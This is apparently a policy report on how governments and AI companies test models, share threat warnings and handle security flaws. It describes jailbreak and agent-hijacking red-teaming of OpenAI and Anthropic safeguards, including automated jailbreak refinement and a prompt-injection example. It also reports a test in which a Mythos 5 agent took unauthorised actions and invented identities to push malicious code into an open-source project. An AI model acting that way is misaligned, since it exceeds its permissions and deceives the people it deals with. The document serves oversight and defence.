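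The team's attack combined two conventional vulnerabilities with a hijack of the agent. It could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where she had logged in. For example, if she had asked the agent to compare hotel prices while it was signed in to her email, the attacker might have been able to send messages in her name. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

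CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Project Zero gives software vendors 90 days, but OpenAI had a slight advantage because its customers didn't have to install a fix. The attack also depended on several flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. OpenAI evidently stopped this attack, but it can't have ended agent hijacking in general, since other people were still hijacking agents in contests a year later.

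The test also shows a limit of early access. The team attacked the product after launch, so customers were probably using it while it contained the vulnerabilities. Early access helped the testers learn where to search, but they would have missed the attack if they had stopped on launch day.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer, and the repairs did not all happen on one date. In May 2025 its testers began looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, models with certain protections removed and its internal rules on what counts as misuse. It also let them read the step-by-step reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. It switched off individual protections on request so that the testers could attack one layer at a time, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

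The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the flaw, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, or retrained its classifiers. Some flaws were gaps in the product's settings that could let harmful material through without any filter checking it.

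By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. UK AISI concluded that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that a real attacker would probably lose their account before succeeding. The second conclusion depends on OpenAI linking the warnings to one person. An attacker who spread attempts over many accounts, or developed most of the method on another company's model, might draw less attention.

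Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI test its Constitutional Classifiers. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger safeguards. Anthropic also gave them the design of those safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests that its rules prohibit. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

The testers found prompt injections that got past early classifiers, which Anthropic patched, and several ways of disguising a forbidden request. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the design of the safeguards, so Anthropic restructured them instead of blocking only that attack. The testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak over many rounds until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic doesn't report how long these repairs took. The redesign presumably took much longer than OpenAI's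 one business day, but it was probably more useful because it dealt with a whole class of attacks.

Neither company published the working attacks, the full reports or the technical details of its safeguards. That was sensible, but the companies also wrote the only detailed public accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that confirms the institute received non-public tools and safeguard details, then refers readers to the companies' websites. NIST also refers readers to them. Both companies' accounts admit to serious flaws, which makes them more credible than ordinary publicity. But the flaws they describe were repaired, and readers can't tell whether the institutes also found flaws that the companies could not fix or chose to leave.

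### The nuclear secrets a company can't hire

CAISI's experts needed great skill to break into ChatGPT Agent but no classified information, so a good private security firm might have found the same attack. Much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, however, and Anthropic could not have built its nuclear classifier properly without the National Nuclear Security Administration.

AI companies need the government's help to test what models know about nuclear weapons, partly for legal reasons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. An Anthropic employee without clearance can't look up the right answer to a weapons question. A former weapons designer could recognise the right answer but couldn't tell the company, and even marking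 a model's answer as correct might reveal a secret. In biology and hacking, much of the relevant knowledge is in journals and manuals, and a company can hire people who know it.

Staff from the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design and maintain US nuclear weapons, also helped develop the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, so that other companies could build similar filters with the agency.

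Other companies could probably copy this for nuclear weapons more easily than for other dangers. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to build a warhead, whereas vaccine researchers routinely ask questions that would also interest someone making a biological weapon. A short list of warning signs for biology would either miss many dangerous questions or interrupt a lot of ordinary science. Even for nuclear weapons, Anthropic has to place some trust in the agency, because it can measure how well its classifier detects the warning signs the agency supplied but can't check whether the agency left any out.

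### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows the government up to 30 days with a new model. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials because it was so good at finding security holes, including in the computer systems of banks and hospitals. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and the companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the shorter period the only substantive difference from a draft that Trump had declined to sign less than two weeks before.

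The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The two sides can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. The order leaves the sharing of vulnerabilities they find to a separate clearinghouse led by the Treasury.

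Under the text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though people often describe them as coming before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. The government's access would start on 1 September at the earliest, two months before the public's. A developer with no partner stage could have to delay its release by up to 30 days, or not at all if it gave the government access while its own staff were still testing.

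Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, but it also means they can't work out their own scores. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much to explain. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the government could use this discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

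The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not meet it. CAISI's agreements fill some of this gap because they also cover biological and chemical risks.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and the protection of intellectual property. These requirements must also cover insider risk, such as an official copying a model's details and selling them, and how the government may use the model. The order leaves the actual rules to the framework. The rule on use matters most for the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. An agency that borrows an excellent hacking model for a month could learn how dangerous it is, but the order itself doesn't rule out spending that time looking for flaws to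 exploit.

The order says that nothing in its early-access section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore can't cite that section to block a release. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its other powers. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, and lifted them on 30 June.

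### Has anyone joined?

The administration did not publish the framework, which was due by 1 August, although an official told CBS News that it was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, officials went through it with AI companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the document at that meeting as a draft and was unsure whether it was final. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

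Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August meeting. Google also attended, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Attending did not commit the companies to anything, and the government has not named any participants. The best evidence that a company has used the process comes from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying of the voluntary review, "But we of course did it." He did not say how long the review took or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

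The government had also worked with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month. This cooperation took place before the framework was ready, so it doesn't show that either company has joined.

Some of the secrecy is hard to defend. There is a good case for hiding the test questions and the exact threshold. But the order classifies only the benchmark, so the administration could publish the rules on who may take part, how officials must protect a model and how long they may keep its details. This wouldn't help an attacker. Keeping the rules private also favours companies that have seen them. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a left-right coalition has asked the White House to publish the framework, and open-source developers were largely left out of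 the preview.

In early August the framework exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although officials told companies they were considering including them. The exemption spares small developers and academics some work. It also leaves out the models for which an early warning would be most useful, since developers can't take them back once they are released.

The order doesn't penalize companies for staying out. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts.

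### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access. Levi and colleagues consider its role more firmly established than the American framework, but in September 2026 Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern inside the institute and the British government. Neither side has publicly explained it.

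UK AISI had recently found serious problems with the previous version. In 122 runs of a hacking test, its researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but a human rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developer's hacking safeguards, so the results don't show how often a customer would see such behaviour. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and the model's own behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some outside hacking tests.

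That pause may be why UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. Another possible reason is that Anthropic was offering the model only to selected American organisations, although UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. Without access, the institute couldn't find flaws for Anthropic to fix before launch. It could presumably test Fable 5.1, the public version built on the same underlying model, but that version blocks much of the sensitive work the institute would want to examine.

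The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited even longer. Anthropic proposed giving it access to Mythos in late May, and the two sides then negotiated for months over what it could see. White House restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but was not going to get Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A foreign institute may therefore need the US government's approval as well as the company's.

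Unlike Britain, the EU also has a legal power to demand access to models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to show whether it is obeying the law. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the work, and can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.

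The Commission must give its reasons for a request and set a deadline. It can first talk to the company about the company's own tests, which may make an evaluation unnecessary. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Arrangement | Can the company refuse? | When testing happens | What it covers |
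|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Yes | Before and after release | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, and product security |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Hacking |
| UK AISI's collaborations | Yes | Before and after release | Safeguards, and dangerous abilities such as hacking |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Not without risking a fine | When the AI Office has legal grounds | Compliance with the Act, and risks to the whole EU |

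The EU's power is stronger than the American and British arrangements, but the AI Office uses it to check whether a company is following the law. The company's lawyers will therefore probably handle the request, and its engineers are unlikely to hold weekly meetings with the evaluators, as OpenAI's did with UK AISI. Article 92 also doesn't entitle the office to examine every model routinely before launch. The Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market. This probably excludes Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to selected American organisations, so European officials would still have to ask Anthropic for access to it.

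## How do AI companies, their customers and governments warn each other of threats?

A government institute usually tests one company's model at a time, but attackers can move between companies. An attacker who loses an account with one company can open one with a rival the same day, and the rival may not recognise him unless the first company warns it.

These warnings carry four main kinds of information. An attack indicator is a technical trace, such as the address of a website that contains hidden instructions for AI agents. A flaw report describes a weakness and how to reproduce it. A banned-account pattern describes how a group of abusive accounts behaved, such as all signing up on the same day and asking the same questions in the same order. A capability finding describes something dangerous that a model can do, such as plan an attack on a power station's control system.

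Flaw reports go to whoever can repair the flaw. Only an AI developer can repair a jailbreak in its own model, but if the model finds a security hole in somebody else's web server, the people who maintain the server's code have to repair it. Gold Eagle, the US government's newest warning system, was created because of AI but deals mainly with holes in ordinary software.

### Why rivals hesitate

A company can detect some attacks only by comparing many accounts. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts to copy its models by distillation. The firms had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to share their findings to learn whether the same firms were also copying OpenAI's and Google's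 models.

Competition law makes AI companies' lawyers nervous about sharing threat information with rivals. Rivals are not allowed to agree on prices, and an agreement to refuse the same customer can be an illegal boycott. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break the law. The safest course is for a company to describe the pattern of misuse and let each rival decide for itself whom to ban.

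A company's staff should use a shared pattern to choose accounts for review, rather than to ban people automatically, because this is fairer to customers. If the pattern wrongly matches one innocent account in 10,000, a company with 100 million accounts would flag 10,000 innocent ones.

Liability is another worry, since a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

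Privacy matters most when companies share information about banned accounts, because the best evidence may be a user's conversations or payment details. A company can often describe the pattern of misuse without sharing those details, but then its rivals can't check whether the ban was justified. Warnings about a model's capabilities are the most likely to reveal trade secrets, since a laboratory that warns competitors about an unreleased model's hacking ability also tells them how good the model is.

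### Six companies and a confidential agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement meant to address these worries. When the Forum described the arrangement in May 2026, its members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers flaws in advanced models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum designed it for risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and serious hacking, so a jailbreak that only produces insults would fall outside its purpose.

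Members can use the information they receive only for safety and security. If Anthropic told Google about a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models, Google could train a filter on it, add it to its tests or search its traffic for it, but could not use the report to plan a competing product. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, though it has not published the agreement's full terms.

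The companies do seem to use it. Before they signed, the Frontier Model Forum had already alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic published and to OpenAI's threat reports. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They had also used shared information to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might send. The Forum says sharing has improved members' security, but it doesn't give the number of warnings or an example of a repair that followed one.

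Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) provides the most specific outside evidence. It cites unnamed people who say the three companies share information through the Forum to detect distillation. This is good news for cooperation in general, but distillation is an easy case because all three companies lose money when somebody copies their models and none has to admit a mistake. A company has less reason to tell its rivals about an embarrassing hole in its own filters.

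Longpre and colleagues found that developers rarely seem to pass flaw reports to competitors. That may still be true, although they consulted their experts within months of the signing, and outsiders would not necessarily know about confidential exchanges. Warnings that go only to the six members also do not reach some important developers, such as SpaceXAI. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies next.

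### The government's playbook and its unfinished centre

CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump's second term began. The agency had developed the guidance with companies and other governments, partly through two exercises in which participants talked through imaginary attacks on AI systems.

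A company that suspects such an attack can voluntarily report it to CISA, using the playbook's checklists to decide what to send. The company describes what happened, which AI system was affected, what traces the attacker left and how widely CISA may share the information. CISA can then check the report, combine it with others and warn possible victims.

The procedure depends on CISA having staff to carry it out. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. An industry source said the cuts made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with.

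In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a permanent AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security and modelled on the centres that banks and other industries already had. The plan proposed no extra spending, according to SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump ‘action plan’*.

In February 2026 the centre was still "a pre-decisional memo", CISA's Nick Andersen said in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He knew of no launch date. Officials were deciding how to divide the leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Meanwhile the administration created Gold Eagle, which had a narrower job and a deadline set by a presidential order.

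| Channel | What it carries | Who takes part | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Six AI companies | In use since 2025 |
| CISA's playbook | Attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them | Any company that chooses to | Published in January 2025 |
| AI information sharing and analysis centre | Threats, vulnerabilities and incidents involving AI systems | Companies and agencies | Still a proposal in February 2026 |
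| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities, especially those that AI finds | Agencies, infrastructure operators, AI companies and open-source projects | Launched in July 2026 |

### How Gold Eagle should work

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The administration launched it, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, about two weeks late. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, helped build the intake system. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency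 would oversee daily operations.

Suppose a bank and a university both use AI models to search the same free program for compressing files. Gold Eagle's first job is to "deconflict" such searches, which means coordinating them so that people don't waste effort on the same code. If both send in the same hole anyway, Gold Eagle's software should recognise the duplicate and help check that the hole is real. A report that meets the rules for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, CERT/CC's existing system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. (In July, officials had described VINCE as the place where reports arrive, so the order of the steps may have changed.)

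A White House official told CNN that a team of engineers from government and industry would then rank and fix the flaws (Gold, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). They might help the compression program's volunteer maintainers write a patch, then tell hospitals and power companies to install it. However, Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international disclosure standards, points out that this plan can prevent duplicate scans only among participants, because other researchers will scan whatever they like. She told Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that a more realistic aim would be to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's searches.

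Ranking flaws centrally is also hard. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency can't all fix flaws in the same order, because each relies on different systems. Government knows things they don't, such as which industries foreign hackers are targeting. It would probably do best to share that knowledge and let each organisation decide what to fix first.

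Dan Lorenc of the security firm Chainguard thinks it is most useful to tell people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. That would help a small water company that may not know a device it bought contains the faulty program. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding firm Corridor, thinks private companies are doing well enough without the clearinghouse. Both men work for companies in this business, and Chainguard runs its own coordination programme.

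### What Gold Eagle has done so far

On launch day, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. An official told The Record that the administrators were still creating a way to share them without leaks. A month later, CISA released the software for screening reports. These announcements give no figures for flaws received, confirmed or repaired, so we can't tell from them whether Gold Eagle has made anyone safer.

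A lack of money and staff may be the main obstacle. The White House said that Gold Eagle would use the government's existing resources, and Moussouris says that CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could go unread for weeks or months. FLARE-AI also sends reports to VINCE, so a report of a universal jailbreak could have to wait for the same specialists who handle a large number of ordinary software bugs.

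The White House didn't name the participating companies, although Anthropic has said it will take part. Shane Barney, a former government security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the government would protect a company that reports a flaw (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). A company might hesitate most to report a flaw when it has no fix, which is also when it most needs help. Gold Eagle relies on the legal protection in the 2015 information-sharing law, and an official said losing the law would leave the effort "fundamentally challenged".

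### The agency missing from the task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA was created to work with infrastructure operators, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Four weeks later, experts in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that the task force could struggle to work with those operators if it left CISA out.

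The criticism is based on CISA's absence from public discussion of the task force, but the agency may be giving advice privately. Still, the omission fits an Axios report that CISA did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in the year, when other agencies did. Axios's sources said that Andersen, by then the acting director, had joined early White House calls about such models but had little influence.

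No official reply to the complaint about the task force is publicly known. CISA did not answer Axios's questions in May. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in June Andersen insisted the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the executive order, but that was four months before the task force existed. CISA still has a part in the government's response, since it said in August that it was helping to run Gold Eagle.

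The task force has since taken up work that CISA would normally do. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November its members discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CISA has asked companies for this kind of information for years. Some experts doubted even before the cuts that CISA protected infrastructure well, but a new group without CISA's contacts will have to build its own.

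### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

An AI company can also warn a software maker directly. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains how the company reports security flaws that its staff or models find in other people's products. OpenAI checks and ranks its findings, contacts the maker, and normally keeps the details private at first. The policy covers commercial and open-source software, including products that OpenAI uses itself, but not jailbreaks of OpenAI's own models.

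OpenAI's policy sets no standard deadline for publishing the bugs it finds, unlike the rules at Project Zero and Anthropic. OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, so it wants to give maintainers time to fix them properly. It can still publish a bug if it decides that doing so is necessary in the public interest. Since publication seems to make vendors patch faster, OpenAI could reasonably set a deadline for companies and stay flexible with volunteers.

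In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they can find and fix security holes before criminals get a similar model. Anthropic judged that the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. It gave the model first to companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations responsible for important software. A hospital without early access could still benefit if one of these organisations fixed a program the hospital used and the hospital installed the patch.

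Maintainers have not kept up with the reports. Moussouris wrote in July that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs Anthropic had reported, about 6%, had been patched. She also wrote that Anthropic's public count of fixed bugs had stayed at 27 since 22 May, which doesn't match the 97. Many of the reports may have been recent, which would make the low repair rate less alarming. But even if 97 is right, about 1,500 known bugs were still unpatched, and each is dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix.

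Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) found that open-source projects suffer more from false AI-generated reports than large companies do, and that some experienced researchers may retreat to private bounties. Lorenc thinks this concern is becoming outdated because people have got much better at using models to separate real flaws from nonsense. If he is right, maintainers will have to act on more of the reports they receive.

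Removing duplicate reports will help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a project receives 20 valid reports a week and can handle five. After 12 weeks it has a backlog of 180. If half of the reports were duplicates and Gold Eagle removed them all, the backlog would still reach 60. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Moussouris wants governments to fund the people who repair open-source code.

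The AI industry has put more money into finding software flaws than into fixing them. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credit for using its model, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Some of the credit can pay for the model to write patches, but a maintainer still has to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking AI developers for funding and hands-on support as well as access (Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

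Companies have also set up coordination programmes. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure for open-source software, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Someone who finds a security flaw may now have to choose between Gold Eagle and several of these programmes. They should normally tell the software's maintainer first, and bring in a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer or the flaw affects many products.

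### What customers can see

A business that builds on an AI model often has the best evidence of an attack. For example, a fraudster might hide text in a claim form that tells an insurer's AI assistant to email him another customer's file. The AI company processes the hidden text and the model's answer, but the insurer can also use its logs to see who submitted the form, which file the assistant opened and whether it sent the email.

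The AI company has a different advantage, since it may see the same hidden text arriving from five other insurers. It can compare those requests later only if it has kept them. In 2025 OpenAI normally stored traffic from business customers' programs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but let approved customers opt out of storage. When nothing is stored, automatic filters can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can go back to an old conversation after a rival AI company sends a warning.

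Short retention also makes slow attacks harder to detect. If an attacker makes one request a day for 60 days, a 30-day log will never contain more than half of the requests. Longer storage would make the pattern easier to see, but it would also leave more confidential material for thieves to steal. Anthropic's arrangement to store detection logs in the customer's own cloud reduces this conflict, but the customer then has to keep the logs long enough and look at the alerts.

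The insurer and the AI company should settle these matters in their contract. For Gold Eagle, Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* advises companies to decide in advance who can report a vulnerability, who responds to alerts and when to call a lawyer. The contract should cover the same points, name people on both sides who will answer at any hour, and list the events that require a call, such as a stolen access key or a prompt injection that made the assistant take an action. It should not require a report of every odd answer, because serious warnings would then be hard to pick out.

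The contract should also state which logs each side keeps, for how long, and who must preserve them once somebody raises an alarm. The insurer's logs should record the model's version, or the AI company may not be able to reproduce the failure. In return, the AI company should promise to tell the insurer about any serious flaw that affects the insurer's assistant, even if another customer found it, and explain what to switch off until there is a fix.

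Confidentiality clauses need two exceptions, or they could stop the AI company and the insurer from passing on useful warnings. The AI company should be free to share the hidden text with other customers, rival developers and CISA, as long as it removes the insurer's name and customer details. The insurer should be free to report the flaw to CERT/CC and to any other developer whose model may have it.

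A large insurer can negotiate such terms, but a small shop usually has to accept whatever the AI company offers. AI companies could put the basic promises in their standard terms. If these included a promise not to close a customer's account just for reporting an attack that came through the customer's own chatbot, small shops would have less reason to keep quiet about such attacks.

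## When should an AI company go to the police?

A mistaken report to the police is harder to undo than a mistaken warning to another company about an attacker. The other company can reopen the account it closed, but police officers may already have questioned somebody or searched her home. AI companies give users' details to the police in response to warrants and other legal demands, in response to urgent requests when somebody's life may be in danger, and sometimes before anyone asks. These unprompted reports, or police referrals, cause most of the disagreement, because the company alone decides whether the evidence is good enough.

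### Legal demands and emergencies

The main US law on the subject is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email in mind. It bars the services it covers from disclosing what their customers write, except in the cases it lists. Courts have not settled whether it covers chatbot conversations, but OpenAI and Anthropic both follow its categories.

Investigators need stronger grounds to get more private information. They can usually get a customer's name with a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval. They may need a court order for other account records, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant. They need a search warrant to read conversations, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI (2026) makes the same division between conversations and other data in its policy on government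 requests. Detectives investigating a fraud could therefore subpoena a suspect's email address and payment details, but they would need a warrant to read the suspect's prompts.

The detectives must also identify the account and say which records they want and from what period. OpenAI will preserve the data for 90 days while they get a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask. The company tells the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger to someone. A foreign police force can sometimes send OpenAI an order from its own courts. Otherwise its government has to go through the US authorities, for example under a treaty.

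The Act lets a company disclose data without a warrant if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury and that there is no time to wait. The company may still refuse. OpenAI asks an officer requesting data to describe the emergency and explain how the data would help. Such checks are worth a short delay, because in 2021 hackers posing as police used forged emergency requests to get customer data from Apple and Meta.

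| Government requests received by OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has the latest figures. Requests of all kinds rose elevenfold in eighteen months to 794 in half a year, which is still few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. It didn't say why it disclosed nothing for the other nine. Some may have been too vague, or OpenAI may have had no useful data.

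Anthropic received far fewer government requests in the same period. It provided data for seven of 20 non-content requests and for both of the content requests, and it received no emergency requests.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

US law makes one kind of report compulsory. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit, as soon as reasonably possible. The largest services can be fined up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly fail to report and up to $1 million for a later failure. OpenAI says its reports may include the material itself and information about the user and the victim. The centre's staff review each report and send it to the police.

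The law doesn't require companies to search for this material, partly for a constitutional reason. If the government ordered a company to search its users' files, a court might treat the company as an agent of the state. The search could then need a warrant, and prosecutors might lose any evidence found without one.

Many companies search voluntarily. Anthropic sent the centre 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for images nobody has catalogued. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same six months, about 160 for every government request it received. The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one picture and also counts follow-up reports.

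A match with a known child-abuse image is strong evidence that the file is illegal, regardless of who uploaded it or why. A conversation about a shooting is harder to judge because it may come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or somebody planning an attack. There is also no national centre whose staff read reports of possible violence before the police do. Copying the child-protection law would therefore require companies to report threats without the strong evidence and central screening that make the existing duty workable.

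No general federal law requires a company to report a user who seems to be planning violence. The Act permits a report in an emergency, whether or not the police have asked for one, and this may help explain why companies look for an "imminent" threat. In less urgent cases, a company could argue that the user consented. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share data to protect other people's safety. Consent is a weaker basis, since few users read the policy.

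Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main page of enforcement figures gives the number of users the company has referred to the police over possible violence. The public therefore can't count OpenAI's referrals, though it can count how often the police have approached OpenAI.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

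Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a 26 February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. They found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referring her to the police.

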